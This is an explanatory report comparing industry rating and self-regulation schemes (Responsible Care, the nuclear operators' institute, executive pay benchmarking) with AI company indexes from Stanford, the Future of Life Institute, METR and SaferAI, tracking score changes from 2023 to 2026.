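In a later article, however, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed standardising the ratings, because that would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and remove the incentive to find a better one. They also found that the noisy ratings still contain some information. Organisations that compare AI companies could keep their separate methods and publish their evidence for each score, so that a company with a B from one and a D from another can find out which fact or judgement explains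 the difference.

The Access to Medicine Index dominates its field. Since 2008, a Dutch foundation has used it to rank about 20 of the world's largest drug companies, roughly every two years, on what they do to get medicines to people in poorer countries. GSK came first in each of the first eight editions, and Novartis overtook it in 2024. GSK's long lead doesn't show that the industry improved, because a company can stay first while every company in the ranking gets worse. The index also covers most of the largest drug companies, so, as with the AI indexes, there is no good unranked group to compare them with.

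### Responsible Care: a common code without penalties

Companies can also organise the comparison themselves. Trade associations rarely impose environmental codes on their members, and according to Nash they have done so only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

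*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. The codes specified practices but not results. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes", but they chose the amount, and a company could technically comply by saving paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

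Shame, shared norms and imitation, the three ways sociologists say organizations come to resemble one another, could all have worked here. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could put pressure on laggards and explain how they had reduced their own waste. If these influences were enough, members should have improved faster than other chemical companies. Otherwise, bad performers could join to improve their reputation and carry on as before.

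King and Lenox tested whether companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut their pollution faster than companies that didn't. They used emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity. The companies that joined were larger and better known, and they polluted more than others of similar size in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster. In one of their two statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members, and in the other there was no clear difference.

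The comparison is difficult because companies chose whether to join. A company might join because it was struggling to reduce its pollution, which would make the programme look less effective than it was, or because it already planned to clean up, which would make it look more effective. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this by using the fact that companies join as a whole but pollute plant by plant. If local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Plants like that one give a fairer estimate of membership's effect.

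A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in the programme did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting this kind of pollution by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly one year's reduction.

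This conclusion depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for other companies. But members' plants also differed in size, in what they made and in how far federal rules on hazardous air pollutants applied to them, and those rules would have forced some of the reductions anyway. The method also assumes that Dow learns nothing from cleaning up in New Jersey that it can use in Louisiana, which seems unlikely to be entirely true. The finding that the programme did not speed up improvement is fairly solid, since two teams reached it by different methods, but the evidence that it made pollution worse is much weaker.

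Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that joining did reduce members' accidents. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and appears on the news, so a manager who learns at a meeting how to prevent one has strong reasons to use the advice. Ordinary emissions mostly harm people outside the company, few of whom know how large the emissions are. Sharing knowledge may have been enough only where companies already wanted the result.

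If the same holds for AI, a voluntary code might improve security a fair amount, since a company loses a great deal when someone steals its model. It would probably do less to reduce risks that fall mostly on the public, such as a model helping someone make a weapon.

From 2005, members had to have an outside body certify them. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But an auditor who checks that a company has a management system is mostly checking paperwork, and a company with nothing to lose by failing has little reason to do more than pass.

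The chemical industry did benefit from its programme. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one company's accident did to the others grew after a major crisis and shrank once the programme was in place. The industry may have earned some of that reduction, given its record on accidents. But King and Lenox suggest that a common code may work as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Once they all sign the same code, the good companies are harder to identify, and any company can say after an accident that it was following accepted practice.

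The commitments that AI companies made in Seoul share several of these features. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can expel a company that misses them. Public comparison could at least reveal the differences between documents that otherwise look much alike.

### Nuclear operators: a ranking in a closed room

In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, American nuclear power companies set up a much stricter programme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that one more serious accident, at any plant, could end the whole industry. This gave each company a direct interest in how well the others ran their reactors.

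The institute sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. The team watches people work and reads the procedures, and the institute then gives the plant an overall grade. The institute does not publish the grades, but each year it tells a meeting of the industry's chief executives which plants are best and worst, so the executive whose plant comes last has to face the people whose businesses it endangers.

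A poor grade can have financial consequences as well as embarrass a company. The operators own a mutual insurance company that considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost a company money before anything has gone wrong.

Besides the insurer, the institute can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a reactor, though the threat of doing so is usually enough. The institute normally keeps its findings confidential, which encourages plant staff to speak frankly. But King and Lenox report that it twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

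American reactors became more reliable over the following decades, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is uncertain how much of this the institute caused, because the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. All the operators joined the institute at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a common problem with programmes in concentrated industries, and as one of their reasons for studying chemicals instead. The evidence for the nuclear programme is therefore mostly Rees's account of how it changed what managers did, while the evidence against Responsible Care is measured emissions.

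The public doesn't see the nuclear grades, but a company's peers and insurer do. In the Wisconsin experiment, each private report went only to the hospital it described, which may explain why those hospitals did less than the ones with public reports. The effect of a bad grade seems to depend on whether the people who see it can make the company uncomfortable, and for a reactor operator, fellow executives may do that better than a newspaper.

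AI companies would find parts of this hard to copy. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could let each other's engineers in. An AI company that did this would be showing its methods to competitors. Competition law may also get in the way. King and Lenox say it limited how far the chemical industry's association could punish its members. An independent body with its own inspectors could avoid exposing companies' methods to competitors, but it would still need a regulator or an insurer willing to act on what it found.

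### How benchmarking raised executive pay

In one field, comparison with peers has pushed a standard upwards for decades. It is the pay of chief executives.

The board of a large American company usually sets its chief executive's pay by looking at what a "peer group" of similar companies pay theirs. Bizjak, Lemmon and Naveen (2008) found that the practice was widespread and had a substantial effect on pay, and that companies typically aimed for the middle of the group or higher. Few boards want to aim lower, since that would suggest that they had hired a below-average chief executive or were about to lose a good one.

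Raising below-median pay to the median doesn't have to push pay up endlessly, though people often say it must because not everyone can be above average. Suppose five companies pay $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million, so the median, or middle value, is $10 million. If the two lowest payers move up to the median, average pay rises, but the median stays at $10 million and the increases stop.

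Suppose the lowest payer decides its chief executive belongs in the top quarter and pays $12 million. The five companies then pay $8 million, $10 million, $12 million, $12 million and $14 million, and the median is $12 million. The two boards now below the median wanted only to match it, so they raise their pay to $12 million, and one board's decision has increased pay at three companies. In a closed group the increases would end there too, until another company moved above the median.

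DiPrete, Eirich and Pittinsky (2010) call these jumps leapfrogging. Using simulations based on American pay records, they showed that large rises for a fairly small number of chief executives each year could spread through peer groups and account for a considerable part of the growth in executive pay since the early 1990s. They argue that total pay can be unreasonable even when nearly every board acts reasonably given what its peers pay.

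Bizjak and colleagues were less critical, concluding that benchmarking was mainly a practical way to find out what a company must pay to keep a valuable person. Both sides agree that companies move towards their peers' pay and that those below the middle move up, but they disagree about whether the higher pay was worth it.

Executive pay keeps ratcheting up because the people close to the decision gain from it. A chief executive gains from a higher pay target, and also when other companies raise theirs, because the next review will start from a higher median. Many directors are or were chief executives themselves. The cost falls on shareholders, each of whom loses too little to contest it. Boards also have some choice of comparison companies, and Faulkender and Yang (2010) found that they tended to choose ones with highly paid chief executives.

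A company with below-average safeguards sends an unwelcome signal, at least to people who read the comparisons, much like a board that pays its executives below the median. But the person choosing a safety target has nearly the opposite incentives from the person choosing a pay target. The company bears the expense and delay of a stricter safeguard, while most of the benefit goes to the public. If its rivals also become stricter, its executives don't automatically gain anything, and they may face pressure to spend more.

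Letting companies choose their own peers then becomes dangerous. A board that wants to pay its executives more looks for generous companies, and an AI company that wants to spend less on safety can look for a lax one. A marginal-risk clause openly allows this by letting a company point to whichever competitor has released the least protected model. Safety standards would then fall in the same way that pay rises, with one careless release lowering what several more careful companies consider reasonable. Outside raters can make this harder by choosing the peer group themselves, since a company can't easily remove a safer rival from someone else's table.

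Some people and companies in the industry gain when the standard rises. A head of security can use a rival's stronger protections to argue for a bigger budget, much as a chief executive can use a rival's salary to argue for a raise. A company that has already paid for expensive safeguards gains if its competitors have to buy them too, because it no longer has higher costs than they do. It therefore has a selfish reason to want their standards to rise, but only until they catch up.

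## Repeated scores of AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Two of the groups that compare AI companies have published enough editions to show change over time. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has had three since October 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has had four since December 2024. Both indexes' average scores have risen and fallen over that time. But both groups changed the companies they covered, the questions they asked or the way they collected answers, so the published averages don't reliably show what the companies did.

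### A rise in 2024 that came mostly from asking

The transparency index uses 100 yes-or-no questions to score what a company discloses about its main model, including the data and computing power behind it, its risks, and how people use it. For the first edition, the team searched the internet for what ten companies had already published, then let the companies contest their scores. The average score was 37 out of 100. Stanford CRFM found that companies earned only 17% of the available points on computing power and 17% on the people who label and write training data.

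*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, released the next May. The researchers kept the same questions and the same standard for earning a point, but they asked companies for the information instead of searching for it. Of the 19 companies they approached, 14 wrote a report answering every question. The researchers scored each report, discussed the scores with the company and published the final version. The average score rose to 58.

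Companies could include previously unpublished facts in their reports, which then became public. They did this for an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, which accounts for much of the rise. Better searching may explain some of the rest. When the Stanford team later tested an AI agent on six companies, the agent found relevant information that human searchers had missed on about 13 questions per company, so the 2023 search probably missed things too.

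Three companies submitted the same model in both editions, so new products can't explain the changes in their scores. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 points, Meta gained 6 and OpenAI gained 1. AI21 had the most room to improve because it started at 25, but OpenAI started at 48 and could also have gained many more points than it did.

If poor grades in 2023 had pushed companies to improve, the companies graded that year should have done better in 2024 than the newcomers. Bommasani and colleagues took this idea from an audit of face recognition by Raji and Buolamwini (2019). An earlier study had found that three companies' systems worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies the earlier study had not covered still had large ones. This is good evidence that a public comparison changed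 AI products.

The transparency index shows no such pattern. Its published figures imply that the eight returning developers and the six new ones both averaged close to 58. Being asked to write a report seems to have affected scores more than having been graded before. But the new developers may have read the first edition and prepared for the second, and companies that agreed to write a report were probably more open than those that refused.

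### How much of the 2025 fall is like for like

In December 2025 the average fell back to 41. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), only nine of the 100 questions were unchanged, 55 were new, and 36 were revised, often to demand more. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for.

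Most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies were scored. The five that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image company Midjourney) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from 55 to 49.

Some of that drop came from a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but left the Stanford team to compile them in 2025, and compiled reports scored about half as much as company-written ones. The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times fell only from 56 to 54, which the harder questions could easily explain.

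So there was little general decline, but individual companies moved a long way. IBM rose by 31 points to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16. Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Six companies have appeared in every edition:

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
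| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **Average** | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| **Spread** | 42 | 34 | 35 |
| **Lowest** | 12 | 41 | 31 |

All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Four still scored higher than in 2023, though Google by only one point, and the two that had led in 2023 were now last. Because the questions became harder, the average of 43 may understate how much more these companies disclose than they did in 2023. The weaker search in 2023 has the opposite effect, because it made the starting scores too low.

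The best evidence of a real decline in disclosure is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 gave the size of its training data and an estimate of the energy used in training, but in 2025 it gave neither. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but not for Llama 4.

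These cases also show that gains in transparency are hard to keep, because each disclosure describes one model. AI21's disclosures about its 2024 model are still public, but the company has to decide again what to disclose about each new model, and its customers give it no credit for having been open about a product they no longer use. A security system or a trained safety team is more likely to carry over from one model to the next.

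### Why the largest developers scored in the middle

Five of the companies in the 2025 edition belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. DeepSeek, at 32, was the only other company in that range. Three companies scored far higher and four scored lower. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little reason to be highly transparent. This corresponds to the case in the small model where the market penalises a company only for being below average.

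The same five member companies averaged 38 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 again in 2025, while the spread between their scores shrank from 42 points to 19 and then to 15. The average was the same in 2025 as in 2023 but the spread was much smaller, which is consistent with the companies converging on the middle.

The details fit a pull towards the average less well. Such a pull should bring companies closer together without changing their order, but the order did change, with Meta falling from first of the five to last. Meta was 17 points above the average for all companies in 2023 and about 10 points below it in 2025. A company trying to avoid a low ranking would have stopped its fall sooner. Most of the narrowing had also happened by May 2024, largely because Amazon's score rose from 12 to 41, and Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only at about that time.

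Forum members might have coordinated their disclosures, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that they did. Google endorses the Forum's method for measuring computing power but declines to say how much it used, citing trade secrets and security. Endorsing a shared method of measurement falls well short of agreeing on what to disclose.

A simpler explanation is that large developers have big policy teams and valuable secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for how they build their models, where an honest answer could help a competitor or someone suing over copyright. They did much better on usage policies and similar documents, which a large company has to write anyway. Such a company would disclose enough for a middling score even if nobody ranked it. This explanation is stronger than the conjecture about rankings because it predicts which points the companies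 win as well as how many. But it also fits Meta poorly. Meta's scores matched those of each other member on fewer than 70 of the 100 questions, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's matched on 85.

The other half of the conjecture, that these companies gain little from leading, is better supported. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask what went into the model. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy on these grounds. Some companies do lead when their customers might pay for it, but Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

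### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades practices that are harder to reduce to yes or no. Each outside expert grades only the domains they know best, and reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each of the six domains, then averages the domain grades. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

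*"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives the first edition's results as letter grades. The later scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
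| OpenAI | D+ or lower | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| **Average of the first six** | – | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
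| **Spread of the first six** | – | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.01 |
| **Lowest of the first six** | – | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.65 |

The trend here also depends on which companies are included. The average score of all companies in the table fell from 1.40 to 1.27 between July 2025 and July 2026, but the average for the six companies present throughout rose slightly.

The lower-scoring companies seemed to catch up between the two 2025 editions, but the change didn't last. By December 2025 the spread had shrunk by almost a quarter, the lowest score had nearly doubled, and Anthropic's score had not fallen. Seven months later, the spread and the lowest score were both almost back to their earlier levels.

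OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best candidates for an upward ratchet, since both improved in December 2025 and kept most of the gain in the next edition. Anthropic's score has stayed within 0.03 points since July 2025, as the small model would predict for a leader that gains nothing from extending its lead. But a company's overall score can hold steady even when it weakens a specific commitment. In the latest of these editions, reviewers found that all three companies had weakened their promises to pause.

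Small changes in these scores mean very little. If one of four reviewers raises a domain grade from C to C+, the domain score rises by 0.075 and the overall score by about 0.01. Two or three changes of that size would account for OpenAI's fall of 0.03 in the latest edition. The Institute's report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

The lowest scores changed more, but these larger changes are not necessarily more informative. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half within a year, though its practices probably did not change that much. When a company discloses little, its grade depends on how reviewers interpret the missing information. In the governance domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

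The reviewers and the questions changed too. Only four of the seven experts who graded in July 2026 had also graded in July 2025. The number of indicators grew from 33 to 35 and then to 37. Some indicators reward agreement with a position as much as safe conduct. For instance, the index now records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

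The Stanford scores are easier to check. In 2025, two people scored each question separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the team published the companies' answers. The Stanford centre has partnerships with some of the companies it scores, including IBM, so it is useful that readers can check the answers behind IBM's score of 95. But scorers can agree much more easily on a yes-or-no question about disclosure than on the quality of a plan for controlling advanced AI.

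### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth in July 2026. Its safety framework grade rose from D+ to C- after it published a fuller document, and reviewers noted that it was doing more testing. But its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. Reviewers cited problems with children's safety, including those behind a $375 million jury verdict against the company.

This could be an example of a company's documents improving while its conduct gets worse. But the Institute had just added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain, and these alone could have lowered that domain's grade. It still shows that an overall grade can rise while the grade for the domain closest to actual harm falls.

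Meta may have improved for reasons unrelated to the index. Reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude after the company reorganised its leadership. The Future of Life Institute also notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Between July 2025 and July 2026 its governance grade went from C- to F and its information-sharing grade from C+ to D. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors.

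xAI had also stopped answering the Institute's survey. Taking part is one of the indicators, and the answers supply evidence for others, so a company can lose points in several places by staying silent. The overall score doesn't show how much of xAI's fall came from its silence and how much from its conduct.

### Who answers the questions

Five of the eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. In the Institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called this a win for transparency. In July 2026, five of nine companies answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as not responding. Since xAI had taken part before, the number of respondents stayed at five only because another company joined them.

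The four companies that didn't respond to the survey also had the four lowest scores. Not responding probably lowers their scores, but a company with few safety practices also has little to report. Grossman's argument about the closed box implies that such companies should disclose their practices once outsiders assume the worst about silence. Reviewers already give these companies Fs, and they still don't respond, which suggests that the grade does them little harm.

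Participation in the Stanford index has dropped much more sharply. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company said its team was too busy, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business selling to enterprises, and a third that it did not consider itself an AI developer.

The amount of work may explain part of the difference. The Institute's survey has about 35 questions, while a Stanford report covers 100 and may need information from several departments. Anthropic answered the Institute's 2026 survey. In 2025 it left its Stanford report for the Stanford team to compile, though it discussed the result with them at length. If companies can choose which comparisons to help with, they have some control over where they look good.

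### Whether an index made a company change

The Stanford reports provide the most direct evidence of influence. Companies answered the index's questions and published their answers through it, and it's hard to see why they would otherwise have disclosed those facts when they did. In 2024 several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

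One of the 2025 disclosures concerns a severe risk, the theft of model weights. Many American developers had promised the White House that they would protect their weights. An earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that made the White House promises had published nothing about how they were keeping this promise. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Stanford index described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of them to do so. The two groups of companies differ, so the shares aren't directly comparable. Describing existing protections also doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

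Companies also got better at answering. In 2025 the Stanford team gave them sample answers, and IBM used the same format for almost all of its own. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified or added information on about 19 questions each, and their final scores were nearly 10 points higher on average. This increase is larger than the 6-point fall among the nine returning companies, so a change in how hard companies work on their replies could be mistaken for a change in how open they are.

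In the July 2025 edition of its safety index, the Future of Life Institute listed changes that it thought companies could make fairly easily. The July 2026 edition shows, for some of these changes, whether companies had made them.

| Recommendation in July 2025 | Addressed to | Position by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Only Anthropic had |
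| Publish a safety framework | Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | Neither had |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling human-level or more capable AI | All seven companies | Reviewers found no credible plan |

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report a danger and how the company will protect them if they do. Publishing an existing policy takes very little effort, so one company out of four is a poor result. Google DeepMind and Meta made partial disclosures, by sharing details in the survey or publishing related material such as an anonymous hotline.

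Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy after the Institute recommended it, but the recommendation may not have been the reason. Anthropic may have been preparing for new regulations that include protections for whistleblowers. OpenAI had published its policy earlier, and the Institute says it did so only after journalists revealed that its contracts restricted what people could say about the company. That reporting may have had more effect than a grade would have.

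There is also no list of equally easy changes that the Institute decided not to recommend, so the one-in-four figure has no baseline.

Interviews could help with this. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's (2022) study of a similar index, which ranked 26 large technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Interviewees may exaggerate or forget, but someone at Anthropic could say whether the company had drafted its policy before July 2025.

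The face recognition audit had two unrated companies it could use as a control group. The AI indices have no good equivalent, since any company they leave out can still read the criteria and see its rivals' grades. The Institute could randomise its recommendations instead, by drawing up a dozen equally easy changes for each of the nine companies and choosing at random which half to publish. It would learn far more from following these changes, about a hundred in all, than from nine overall grades.

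## What the frameworks share and where they differ

An index grades a company as a whole, so two companies with the same grade may have promised different things. METR and SaferAI instead went through the frameworks passage by passage. They found that most of the frameworks have the same parts, but that these parts vary widely in strength.

### The elements most frameworks contain

METR's first catalogue, in August 2024, listed nine elements shared by the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR checked the frameworks of nine more companies for the same elements in March 2025, and did another check in December.

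| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Timetable for tests | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |

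The original three frameworks have every element because METR chose elements that all three shared. The nine newer ones had 57 of a possible 81 in March (70%) and 62 in December (77%). They strongly resemble the first three, but the method could only detect that resemblance. The table would have no row for something a later company invented, such as NVIDIA's regular safety drills.

The elements common to all twelve frameworks are also fairly easy to promise. A company can commit to updating its policy, or to some kind of oversight, without delaying a release. Halting development could set it back months, and four of the twelve frameworks give no conditions for halting. By METR's count, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA also have no capability thresholds, so it is hard to tell what would trigger stronger safeguards there.

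METR also lists the risks that each framework covers. Eleven of the twelve include biological weapons in some form, but only six name automated AI research, where models speed up the development of new models. Only Cohere leaves out biological weapons, and it concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

A count like this gives a vague promise the same weight as a firm one. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI found that most pause commitments use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". During 2025, xAI's framework went from five of METR's elements to six, but SaferAI lowered the framework's scores for outside testing because the new version replaced "would" with "may". METR's December figure for halting development also includes Anthropic, which has since withdrawn its promise to pause whatever its rivals do.

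### What a company could score by copying its peers

SaferAI's study scores how strong a company's commitments are as well as whether they exist, and it marks down vague wording. Its 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards and security) and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one.

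The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. They are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard, based on industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company has 18% of the safety it needs, and the differences between companies are more informative than the scores themselves.

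To find out how much a company could improve by adopting provisions that already exist, SaferAI calculated a peer ceiling. It took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and averaged these scores using the usual weights. Suppose there were only two criteria, equally weighted. One company scores 90% on the first and 10% on the second, averaging 50%, and another scores 10% and 50%, averaging 30%. The ceiling averages the 90% and the 50% to get 70%, which is higher than either company's own score.

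By combining provisions that companies already use, a company could score up to 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. But nobody knows whether a provision that suits one company would work at another.

The peer ceiling is probably a little too high because it takes the best of the twelve companies' scores on each criterion. If the scorers were too generous to one company, the error is likely to raise the ceiling but barely move the median. Adding a thirteenth company could raise the ceiling but never lower it, so a rising ceiling would be weak evidence of an upward ratchet unless the set of companies stayed the same.

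| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Median to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |

The gap is widest in governance because almost every good provision exists at some company, but hardly any company has more than a few. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and promises yearly external audits. OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews test results and a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy and protects staff who report breaches of it. Microsoft is the most explicit about who is responsible for each risk. Many of these provisions are either present or absent, so the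 best score on a criterion is often 75% or 90% while the median is close to zero.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow governance practices from banks, airlines and nuclear operators, which have long had risk committees and internal auditors. No industry has a proven way to estimate the chance that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. If so, companies' governance is weak because they haven't adopted existing practices, while their risk analysis is weak because the methods may not exist yet. Comparison should help more with governance, since companies that lag behind can see what to copy. A company could set up a risk committee in a month, although giving it the power to stop a launch would be harder.

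Some companies have started to address governance. Google DeepMind scored only 12% in this area, and the April 2026 version of its framework added a section on it, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new section thin.

Measuring companies against their peers also hides what they all lack. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover unknown kinds of risk, and all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. A company that matched its best rival on these points would still have promised very little, so people who publish comparisons also need a standard from outside the industry.

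### When smaller companies lead

SaferAI calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the "frontier five" because their models were the most capable at the time. One of the seven other companies scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. If all twelve companies had been equally likely to come first, those seven would have led on about 38, so the five still led more often than they would have by chance. But Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the median in governance.

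Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations. The outsiders may have better practices that the leading developers could learn from. Or they may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes it easier for them to write an ambitious document.

A strong provision may reflect real experience or a promise that was easy to make, and which is more likely depends on the provision. Microsoft has the highest score for internal audit because its framework comes under corporate audit procedures that exist regardless of AI, so the score seems to reflect real experience. But a company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous level of ability gives up nothing by promising to stop there, while the same promise from OpenAI or Anthropic could delay their most valuable product.

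A third possibility is that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored well partly because SaferAI contributed to writing its framework, which SaferAI disclosed. G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Even if the scorers were unbiased, a company that takes advice from an organisation with firm ideas about risk management will tend to write what that organisation looks for. It would help to know whether G42's yearly audits have taken place and what they found.

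SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind nearly twice Meta's score in its edition of the same month. Meta's framework describes in some detail how an attack might unfold, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion. But the Institute also counted research, testing and conduct.

### One model, three cyber thresholds

Companies that name the same danger may respond to it at different points. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds of the three main developers. The table paraphrases these thresholds.

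| Company and level | A model crosses it if it... | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of exploitable flaws | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | What the model can do |
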